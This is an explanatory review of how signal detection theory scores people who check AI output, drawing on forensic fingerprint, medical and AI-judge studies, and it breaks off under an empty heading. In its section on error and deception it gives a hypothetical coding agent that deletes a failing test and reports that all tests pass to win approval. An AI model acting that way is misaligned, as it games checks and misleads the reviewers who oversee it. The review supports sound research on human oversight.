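# How evaluator expertise and time pressure shape human detection of AI errors and deception

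## How signal detection theory scores a person who checks AI output

In human oversight of AI, a person called the *overseer* examines what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and has the power to stop it. Editors check AI-written text, programmers check AI-written code, and doctors check AI readings of scans. Laws and ethical guidelines in many parts of the world call for such checks where a wrong output could do serious harm. An overseer's effectiveness depends on how well they can tell flawed outputs from sound ones and on how readily they report a problem when they are unsure. A simple count of right and wrong verdicts doesn't separate these two factors.

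Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell a signal from noise from their overall tendency to answer "yes". Engineers and statisticians developed it around the middle of the twentieth century for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a dot on a screen was an enemy ship, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score fingerprint examiners and lists diagnostic medicine, weather forecasting, eyewitness identification and personnel selection among the other fields that have adopted it. A person who checks AI output has the same kind of task as the radar operator, where the signal is a flawed output and answering "yes" means flagging it.

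### The task and its four outcomes

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played heart recordings to 48 physicians, 18 of them still final-year students. An AI system labelled each recording normal or abnormal, and the physician then made the final decision to keep or override that label. If the patient has a heart murmur and the AI wrongly labels the recording "normal", a physician who overrides the label scores a hit, and one who keeps it scores a miss. If the heart is healthy and the label "normal" is right, overriding it is a false alarm.

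| | Overseer flags the output | Overseer passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

To fill in this table, researchers need the *ground truth*, the known correct verdict on each output, which in the heart study came with the recordings. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. The other two cells follow from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Researchers who study how people rely on AI often use other words for misses and false alarms. For example, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, which is a false alarm.

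Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. In the last part of the heart study, Schlicker and colleagues made every AI label wrong, and the physicians gave the right verdict on 58% of recordings, which was their hit rate. With no correct labels to override, they had no false-alarm rate, and a physician who distrusted every label would have scored 100%. The same problem arises when models are the judges. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of AI-made portraits, compared with 84.7% for the human observers. But it also called 68.2% of real photographs AI-made, compared with 14.3% for the humans.

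### Error and deception

Some flawed outputs are honest errors. A coding agent might report that a program passes its tests because it misread the test log, with nothing in how it produced the report serving to mislead anyone. *Deception* is output that leads the checker to a false belief in pursuit of some end. If the agent deletes the failing test and then reports that all tests pass, because a passing report wins approval, the reviewer forms the same false belief, but this time through deception. This definition depends only on whether the misleading output served an end, so one can apply it without settling whether an AI system has intentions in the human sense.

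An overseer who passes a flawed output scores a miss, whether the flaw is an honest error or a deception. The two differ in the evidence they leave, because an honest error leaves traces that no one has hidden or arranged, while a deceiver can remove them or put reassurance where the reviewer will look.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate case, with language models as the overseers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. In one condition, each recommendation came with a record stating that the assistant had re-checked the relevant requirement and found it satisfied, which was false for the flawed recommendations. The overseers still caught nearly every flaw. However, the false statement came from a template and served no goal of the assistant's, and the customer review that exposed the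 flaw stayed visible throughout. The result is reassuring about false assurances when the contrary evidence is in plain sight, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it has no bearing on errors that someone has concealed.

### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory uses a single number to represent how strongly an overseer suspects that an output is wrong. Flawed outputs get higher numbers on average, but some correct answers look suspicious because they are clumsily worded, and some wrong ones read well. In the model, plotting how often each number occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and one further to the right for flawed outputs. The overseer picks a cut-off on this scale and flags every output above it.

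*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Put zero at the midpoint, so that sound outputs centre on −d′/2 and flawed outputs on +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then the share of flawed outputs above the cut-off is H = Φ(d′/2 − c), and the share of sound outputs above it is F = Φ(−d′/2 − c). Write z for the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a position on the curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. This gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other isolates d′, and adding them isolates c:

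d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

An overseer who cannot tell flawed output from sound output flags both at the same rate, so their d′ is 0 however often they flag. A positive c means the overseer flags only on strong evidence, and a negative c means they flag readily. In the pooled portrait figures above, d′ is about 2.1 and c is close to 0 for the human observers, while d′ is about 1.3 and c is −1.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model had a higher hit rate only because its cut-off was low.

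"Sensitivity" here means d′, although in medicine and in the guide by Robson and colleagues it means the hit rate.

If an overseer keeps the same d′ but moves the cut-off from strict to lenient, the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) rise together. Plotting H against F at each cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic, or *ROC curve*. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output looks worse to the overseer than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always tells the two apart. When the two bell curves have equal spread, d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

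A single set of flag-or-pass decisions gives only one point on the curve, so researchers have to extrapolate the rest. They can observe more points by asking for graded answers. Robson and colleagues had fingerprint examiners rate each pair of prints from 1 to 12, then computed the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff on that scale and measured the area under the points. This "empirical AUC" requires no assumption about bell curves.

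### Two reviewers with nearly equal skill

Reviewer A flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. Reviewer B flags 50% of flawed outputs and only 5% of sound ones. A has a much better hit rate and B a much better false-alarm rate, but they discriminate almost equally well. A's d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, B's is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64, and both have an AUC of about 0.88. They differ mainly in their criterion, which is 0 for A and 0.82 for B. If A became strict enough to flag only 5% of sound outputs, A's hit rate would drop to about 52%, close to B's 50%.

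Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on the *base rate*, which is the share of reviewed outputs that are flawed. With base rate b, accuracy is b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F).

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy when 50% are flawed | Accuracy when 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 5% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 72.5% | about 95% |
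| Someone who approves everything | 0% | 0% | no skill | none | 50% | 99% |

In 10,000 outputs with a 1% base rate, 100 are flawed. Reviewer A catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1,980 sound outputs. Reviewer B catches 50 and wrongly flags 495. The person who approves everything catches none but has the highest accuracy of the three. Robson and colleagues make the same point with a doctor who declares every patient healthy when 1% have a disease, and is right 99% of the time. Approving everything is more accurate than Reviewer B whenever fewer than one output in eleven is flawed, and more accurate than Reviewer A whenever fewer than one in five is.

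So we can't use accuracy to rank these people by skill or to decide who would make the better safeguard. Who is better depends on where the criterion should be set, given the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is.

A group checking AI advice can be more accurate overall than another group while catching fewer of the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. The second group was more accurate (66.9% versus 61.8%), but it overrode both wrong and correct advice less often. It overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared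 with 43.8% in the verdict-only group, and correct advice 22.6% of the time, compared with 32.2%.

If an override counts as a flag, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 with the bare verdict and 0.38 with the rich one, both very low, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. With the rich verdict, participants mostly just agreed with the AI more often. The drop in overrides of wrong advice was not statistically clear across the study's four display conditions taken together, but it was when Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who did not. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%, well above either group.

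A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so no finite d′ can be calculated for someone who approves everything or who catches every flaw in a short test. The usual correction, which Robson and colleagues describe and Chen and colleagues apply, adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to both the flawed-item and sound-item counts. It is harmless when flawed and sound items are about equally common. But for the person who approved all 10,000 outputs, H becomes 0.5/101 and F becomes 0.5/9,901, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 for someone with no skill. This is one reason to test overseers on roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound items instead of on their ordinary workload.

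### Where the assumptions give way

The formulas rest on assumptions that fit radar detection better than code review. One is that the two bell curves have the same spread. Flawed outputs probably vary more than sound ones, because some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible. Suppose that impressions of flawed outputs have twice the standard deviation of impressions of sound ones, and that the peaks are two standard deviations of the sound curve apart. An overseer who flags 20% of sound outputs then catches 72% of the flawed ones, for a calculated d′ of 1.42. If the same overseer becomes stricter and flags only 5% of sound outputs, the hit rate falls to 57% and d′ rises to 1.82. Skill seems to have improved, but only the cut-off has changed. Researchers can detect this problem by collecting graded ratings and computing an AUC from them.

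Researchers can test how well the separation of skill from readiness holds by deliberately shifting the criterion and checking whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, did this by reversing the order of the two answer options and by stating in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Similar manipulations would work on human overseers.

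The formulas also require the evidence to lie along a single dimension. Code review doesn't meet this requirement, because security holes, wrong calculations and badly named variables are different kinds of flaw, and a reviewer may be excellent at spotting one kind but unable to spot another. A single d′ is then an average over the mix of flaws in the test, and it will change if the mix changes.

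This scoring also requires a yes-or-no answer, but real overseers ask the author questions, approve part of a change or say that they cannot tell. Robson and colleagues advise recording "inconclusive" responses separately from forced choices, so that an examiner still commits to an answer that can be scored.

Long documents raise the harder problem of what counts as one item. Suppose Reviewer B reads a report of 40 passages and, as before, has a 50% chance of flagging each flawed passage and a 5% chance of flagging each sound one. The chance of at least one flag is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) for a report with no flaws and 93% for a report with one. The reviewer's d′ is 1.65 when scored by passage, but only about 0.36 when scored by whether the report drew any flag. The reviewer also marks the actual flaw in only half of the flawed reports, and the remaining "hits" come from flags on sound passages.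 To exclude such accidental hits, Chen and colleagues record "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the requirement it broke. In their study, 98% of catches passed this stricter test. Scoring reviews of long outputs requires an equivalent test.

Mixed units make comparison difficult too. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) reports on AI systems that reviewed documents with four embedded defects each. It calculates the hit rate per defect but the false-alarm rate per clean document, so a d′ based on these rates isn't comparable to one that uses documents for both. In a codebase, even the passage may be the wrong unit, because two files can each be fine alone but fail together, and a missing safety check has no location. If a reviewer never opens the file that contains a flaw, the formulas would still count a miss and treat it as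 poor discrimination or reluctance to flag.

Sometimes a person has to detect a problem that is spread over many outputs. In the heart study, the AI's reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, across four blocks of ten recordings. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that it had been getting worse, and 18 did when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly whether anything about the system had changed. A physician can override a fair number of wrong labels without noticing that the system has broken down. Scoring the ability to notice a breakdown would take a different test, in which each item is a whole run of outputs and some runs come from a system that is working normally.

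### The proposal to analyse oversight this way

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for treating human oversight as a signal detection problem. They hold that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, which requires people to detect errors reliably. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

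They group the influences on both quantities into task-related, system-related and person-related factors. The grouping is useful mainly as a reminder that training the overseer is one option among several. Any of these factors might affect sensitivity, the criterion or both. The used-car experiment changed the system's display, which moved the criterion far more than d′. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI had extracted. One varied what participants learned before the task, the other varied how the information was displayed, and both changed how well people detected errors. Only measurement can show how much of such an effect comes from better discrimination and how much from a shifted threshold, which is a good part of the argument for using signal detection theory.

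Inaccuracy fits the scheme easily, because a heart either has a murmur or does not. Unfairness is harder to score because, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system screens 100 men, 50 of them qualified, and 100 women, 30 of them qualified. It shortlists 40 of the men and 24 of the women, all of them qualified. The result is fair if fairness means equal chances for equally qualified people, since 80% of the qualified applicants in each group got through, but unfair if it means equal selection rates, since the rates are 40% and 24%. An overseer who flags this shortlist scores a hit under the equal-rates standard and a false alarm under the other, so their d′ would partly reflect whether they share the test designer's view of fairness. The unit being scored is also a problem, because no single rejection shows a selection rate.

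The law does not remove this difficulty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, discusses a similar hiring case, in which the company that supplies the system sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own ground truth. It is unclear whether an overseer who works for the employer is bound by that choice. According to the analysis, the ground truth in such tasks is liable to change, which makes it difficult to establish that an overseer judged wrongly. Scores for detecting unfairness are therefore only as reliable as the agreement on the standard behind them, and a report of such scores should state which standard it used.

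### Studies that code the signal differently

Published values of c are easy to misread because researchers define the signal differently. Chen and colleagues count rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, so their figures can be read directly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite coding, following the framework of Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A hit is following correct AI advice, a false alarm is following incorrect advice, and a negative c means that the person accepts advice readily.

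In ten datasets, Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI's advice differed from the answer a person had already reached. People took the advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues treat taking the advice as the "yes" response, so H is 34% and F is 20%, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. If flagging is the "yes" response instead, H is 80% and F is 66%, so d′ is still 0.43 but c is −0.63. The same people are conservative about taking advice in the first coding and quick to flag in the second. They also look much quicker to flag than the used-car participants, largely because these figures cover only cases in which the person already disagreed with the AI.

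Some results cannot be converted by changing a sign. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with or without AI help. Saying "present" when the theme was there counted as a hit. AI recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on what accompanied them, with no measurable difference in accuracy or d′. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the criterion shift. But the lower c means only that people needed less evidence to say "present". It does not indicate whether they had become readier to accept the AI's advice or to reject it.

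| Study | What counts as a hit | Conversion to "flagging a flawed output" |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rejecting a flawed recommendation | None needed |
| Berger and colleagues | Following correct AI advice | New H = 1 − old F; new F = 1 − old H; d′ stays the same and c changes sign |
| Benk and Miller | Saying that a theme is present when it is | Not possible from d′ and c alone |
| Robson and colleagues | Saying "same source" when two fingerprints match | Not applicable: the examiner judges prints, not another party's output |

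## How forensic and diagnostic tests measure examiners

Both d′ and c are calculated from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and people can't usually learn either rate from ordinary work. A fingerprint examiner who declares a match rarely learns whether it was right, and a reviewer who approves AI-written code may hear of a flaw only if it causes trouble later. Researchers therefore measure the two rates with test items whose answers they already know. Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to design these tests, partly because US courts ordinarily consider a technique's error rate before admitting expert testimony based on it.

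In the forensic tests below, the signal is a match. A false alarm is therefore a wrongly declared match, which forensic papers call a "false positive". A "false negative" is a verdict of "different fingers" when the prints do match.

### Building the test

Robson and colleagues illustrate the design with their own experiment, in which they compared 44 professional fingerprint examiners with 44 untrained people on pairs of prints from real case files. The researchers knew whether the two prints in each pair came from the same finger.

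In Robson and colleagues' study, each person judged 12 pairs of fingerprints from the same finger and 12 from different fingers. Professionals recognised 77% of the true matches and novices 70%. The gap was much larger on pairs from different fingers, where professionals wrongly declared a match 12% of the time and novices 52%. Same-finger pairs alone would have hidden most of the professionals' advantage. Combining both results gives a d′ of about 1.9 for the professionals and 0.5 for the novices. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* used only same-finger pairs, so it could not distinguish good examiners from merely "cocky" ones, meaning those content with little evidence.

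The items also have to be hard enough to separate professionals from novices. Robson and colleagues chose pairs that were very difficult to tell apart. When they simulated progressively easier versions of the test, the two groups' scores converged near the top of the scale until they were indistinguishable. On a test that is far too hard, the scores would converge near the bottom. Including novices exposes both problems, because a high score from professionals alone could mean either that they are skilled or that the items are easy.

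A test needs more items per person to compare individuals than to compare groups. Twenty-four items per person were enough to compare groups of 44. For one examiner with a true d′ of 1.9, though, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.6 with 12 items of each kind, so a score of 1.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.1. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.2. An organisation therefore needs a much longer test to rank its reviewers than to find out whether a training course helps on average.

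Even a comparison of groups can mislead if one group happens to get easier items. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that had no effect, then included three very easy items among the 24 that people judged afterwards. More than half of the simulated experiments showed a statistically significant improvement. With four easy items, tests needed up to 96 items before most of the false effects disappeared, and up to 192 when AUC was the score. The researchers propose drawing each person's items at random from a larger pool. In their own experiment, each professional also judged the same randomly drawn items as a novice of the same gender and similar age and education.

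The 12-point rating scale has no midpoint, so every rating also counts as a binary decision, and the same answers yield both d′ and AUC. Participants received no feedback during the test; feedback could have shifted their thresholds partway through.

### The fingerprint "black box" study

A "black box" study measures whether examiners' conclusions are right without examining how they reach them. The best known is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011). They recruited 169 practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each judged about 100 fingerprint pairs from a pool of 744, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the crime-scene print.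 The examiners had several weeks, and could declare a match, exclude one, answer "inconclusive" or reject the crime-scene print as unusable.

In 4,083 comparisons of a usable print with one from a different finger, the examiners made 6 false identifications, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The false-negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one false negative. Ulery and colleagues point out that the culture examiners work in treats a false identification as the worse mistake. The two rates are consistent with a strict threshold for declaring a match.

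Five people made the six false identifications, which is too few errors to measure any one examiner's false-positive rate. The average rate also depends on which examiners take part. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 156 examiners and a newer database. False identifications made up 0.2% of all answers on different-finger pairs, and one participant made most of them.

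Examiners answered "inconclusive" on a large share of the same-finger pairs, neither matching nor excluding them, so the hit rate is lower than 100% minus the 7.5%. Applying signal detection theory here requires a model with two thresholds.

### What a small threshold shift does

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted such a model to the 2011 data. On its axis of perceived similarity, the curve for different-finger pairs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best-fitting curve for same-finger pairs has a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. Examiners declare a match above 2.97, exclude one below 1.21, and answer "inconclusive" in between. The AUC is about 0.97, so these examiners distinguished same-finger from different-finger pairs very well.

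The table shows what happens if they keep that skill and lower the threshold for declaring a match.

| Threshold for a match | True matches identified | False identifications per 10,000 different-finger pairs | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 (fitted) | 64% | 15 | about 430 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 30 | about 230 |
| 2.50 | 75% | 62 | about 120 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 228 | about 37 |

These figures follow from the published means and standard deviations. Thompson gives slightly higher ratios: about 500 for the first row, 250 for the second and 39 for the last.

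Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.75, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, doubles the false identifications and adds a few true matches. This happens because the threshold is far out in the tail of the different-finger curve, where a small shift adds a large proportion of cases, but near the middle of the same-finger curve, where it adds a relatively small one.

Thompson worries that such shifts go unnoticed. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may accept slightly less similarity. The volunteers in the 2011 study also knew they were being tested, and their thresholds may differ in casework. Even in tests, examiners don't always repeat their own decisions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs about seven months later. The examiners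 repeated roughly 90% of their definite decisions, and most of the changed ones became "inconclusive". The 0.1% figure therefore applies to these examiners at the threshold they used in the test, and it may not hold in a police laboratory.

Thompson also modelled where the threshold for a match should be, using a simplified legal system in which convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The best threshold was the strictest one tried, 3.5, if 10% of suspects were guilty, and the most lenient, 1.75, if 90% were. Thompson still advises against adjusting the threshold case by case, because examiners hear only the police and prosecution's account of the other evidence, and because a lenient threshold puts innocent suspects at greater risk.

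### The dispute over "inconclusive" answers

Two error rates, one for false identifications and one for false exclusions, can't describe a test with three possible answers, as Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) show in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to everything has error rates of zero, and so does one who gets every pair right. This matters in practice because well over 40% of the answers in Ames II, a large study of firearms examiners, were inconclusive, according to *A call for open science in forensics*.

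Researchers disagree about whether to include inconclusive answers when calculating error rates. In one study of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions on samples by different writers were false positives, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues for leaving out the inconclusive answers, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that they count inconclusives neither as errors nor as correct decisions, and that they had also reported the rate without them. The difference between the two rates is small here but grows with the share of inconclusive answers.

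Robson and colleagues discuss an older handwriting study in which professional examiners were right on 73% of samples, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%. Novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and inconclusive on 8%. Which group ranks higher depends on the measure, because the novices gave more correct answers but the professionals made fewer errors. The figures don't show whether the professionals were better at recognising weak evidence or just less willing to give a definite answer.

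Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, proposes requiring examiners to choose "same source" or "different source" on every item and rate their confidence on an eight-step scale. The ratings would produce an ROC curve that includes the hard items examiners now decline to judge. A test with known answers would also show how often a particular examiner is right at each level of confidence, and Albright proposes that jurors use that record to interpret the examiner's confidence in a real case.

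There are good objections to the courtroom part. Crime-scene prints are often partial or degraded, and Swofford and colleagues argue that the evidence sometimes doesn't justify a definite answer. The link between confidence and accuracy may also not hold when the material changes. In Albright's own model, if examiners keep the same cut-offs for cartridge cases that have weathered after firing, they are right less often at each level of confidence. Albright points to eyewitness research, in which confidence predicts accuracy across quite different viewing conditions, but accepts that this still needs testing on forensic examiners.

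An inconclusive answer can also be informative. In Thompson's fitted model, examiners answer "inconclusive" on about 29% of same-finger pairs and 11% of different-finger pairs, so the answer favours a match with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. For this reason, Swofford and colleagues want studies to publish the rate of every kind of answer. They object to any single summary, including AUC, that doesn't let readers recover those rates.

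Forced choice seems clearly better for measuring skill, because otherwise a cautious examiner can improve their score by declining the hard items. Recording "inconclusive" as a separate answer, as Robson and colleagues recommend, preserves the information that a forced choice alone would lose. Someone testing people who review AI output could do the same by asking for a provisional verdict before the reviewer escalates an output or requests an explanation.

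### Easy tests and announced tests

Forensic laboratories regularly give their staff proficiency tests, and examiners cite the results in court. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) examine the firearms tests of Collaborative Testing Services, a major commercial provider. Error rates on these tests are generally 1% or less. But the provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier, and the tests routinely include bullets from a completely different type of gun, which almost everyone rules out correctly. A near-perfect score on such items overstates skill, because they can identify people who lack basic competence but can't show how a competent examiner would do on a difficult case.

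One of the provider's tests in 2023 had very different results. Examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from a known gun, and none did. On the easy bullet, 98% of answers were correct, but on the other three, 19% were false matches and nearly half were inconclusive. A professional committee found that some participants had assumed there had to be a match. Without any true matches, the test has no hit rate, so nobody can calculate from it whether the examiners discriminated badly or had a low threshold for declaring a match.

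That assumption is one problem with announcing a test, because people start to reason about the test as well as the evidence. A better-known problem is that people take extra care when they know someone will check their answers. Ulery and colleagues told their examiners to be as diligent as in casework but could not confirm that they were. Without covert tests for comparison, it is hard to tell how much announcing a test inflates scores, which is why the American Association for the Advancement of Science has recommended slipping known samples into routine casework.

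### Experts checking an AI judge

The same method works on AI output if the flaws are already known, and the most direct way to ensure that is to plant them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. For some qualities, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points away. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

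The signal here is a flawed output, so the results need no recoding. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the 80 sound scores:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = −[z(0.44) + z(0.10)] / 2 = −(−0.15 − 1.28) / 2 ≈ 0.7

The AUC from the full agreement ratings was 0.77. Under the equal-spread assumption, that corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.77), or about 1.0, so the two methods give nearly the same result. The experts had some ability to tell bad scores from good ones but were reluctant to flag scores. With the same d′ and a c of 0, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 29% of the sound scores.

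The catch rate also rose with the size of the error. Experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, d′ rises from about 0.7 for two-point errors to 1.4 for four-point errors.

Natural errors would probably have been harder to catch. The experts had already scored every video themselves, which gave them an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. Dong and colleagues also discarded planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video alone. Without a novice group, the study could not measure how much of the d′ came from teaching experience.

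Noticing a bad score also led to little action. After seeing the AI's score, the experts revised 21% of their own ratings where that score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound.

### When the answer key is uncertain

A planted score is an error only if the score it replaced was about right. In the EduPanel study, a single researcher decided the right scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. That is a weak basis for an answer key, but the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.78 with four alternative keys built only from the experts' own first ratings.

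Answer keys built from majority opinion can also be wrong. One of the videos placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A key based on their consensus would have marked the AI's correct objection as an error. The 2023 bullet test had a similar problem; its provider accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer.

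For some kinds of AI output, expert opinion is the only answer key available. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, compared human judgments on pairs of AI safety proposals with expert labels, and estimated that humans match those labels 77% of the time. The other 23% includes both mistakes by the people judging and mistakes in the labels. If the judgments and the labels are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. On that assumption, a person with perfect judgment would match the labels only 87% of the time. If the judges and the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than the formula predicts, so p is lower than 0.87.

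Random mistakes in an answer key make a good reviewer look worse. A reviewer who flags 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.6. If the key is wrong on a random 13% of items and half the outputs are flawed, the reviewer's measured d′ drops to about 1.7. If only 5% are flawed, it drops to about 0.75, because roughly three-quarters of the items the key lists as flawed are sound.

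An answer key is better when several experts label the items without seeing the AI's verdict or one another's labels. Scoring an additional expert against that key gives a realistic ceiling for everyone else's scores. Test designers can also drop items the experts disagree on, which makes the key more reliable but also makes the test easier.

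## What expertise adds and where it fails

An answer key built from expert opinion is wrong wherever the experts are wrong, and an organisation that relies on experts to check AI output takes the same risk. People call reviewers experts for different reasons. A cardiologist who checks an AI's reading of a heart recording has knowledge of the subject. A fingerprint examiner has practice at the checking task itself, including training exercises that reveal mistakes. A programmer who uses a coding agent every day may have no more subject knowledge or checking practice than a colleague, but should know something about the faults such agents typically produce. Any of these kinds of expertise might raise d′, move c or both.

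### Fingerprint examiners and novices

Fingerprint studies measure the effect of practice most clearly. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) compared 37 experts with 37 novices. Experts recognised 92.1% of the matching pairs. On pairs that looked alike but came from different fingers, they wrongly declared a match in 3 of 444 judgments (0.7%). Novices did worse than experts mainly on these lookalikes.

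*Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* reports a close replication with 36 experts and 36 novices, who had 20 seconds for each pair. Both groups recognised 71% of the matching pairs. Experts wrongly judged 8.5% of the non-matching pairs to be matches, compared with 50% for novices.

These studies count recognising a match as a hit. To apply their results to AI oversight, suppose an AI system proposed every pair as a match and a person had to reject the wrong ones. A non-matching pair is then a flawed output, and answering "different" counts as flagging the pair.

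| | Flawed proposals flagged (H) | Sound proposals flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Tangen and colleagues | 99.3% | 7.9% | 3.9 | −0.53 |
| Experts, replication | 91.5% | 29% | 1.9 | −0.41 |
| Novices, replication | 50% | 29% | 0.55 | +0.28 |

In the replication, experts and novices wrongly flagged sound proposals equally often, so the experts' only advantage was catching more flaws. Their d′ was more than three times as high, and they also needed less evidence before flagging. Robson and colleagues tested 44 experts and 44 novices and found d′ values close to those in the replication, 1.9 for experts and 0.5 for novices. The higher figure from 2011 is probably due more to the choice of prints and the testing conditions than to better examiners.

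### Caution comes before accuracy

*Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* describes a follow-up experiment that added trainees to the comparison. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones. They were only more reluctant to declare a match. In the overseer's coding, their c was lower than the novices', but their d′ was no different.

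For this reason, a training course can easily look successful if it is judged only by the flaws people catch. If the novices in the table lowered their c from 0.28 to −0.12 without gaining any skill, they would catch 65% of flawed proposals instead of 50%, but they would also wrongly flag 44% of sound ones instead of 29%.

Skill did come later, but trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified experts with an average of 17.5 years. The extra 14 years seem to have added little accuracy, perhaps because examiners rarely learn from casework whether they were right. The experiment compared different people at one point in time, though, so the better trainees may have been the ones who stayed. It also used prints from real cases, whose true source is uncertain.

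### Skill that stays with its material

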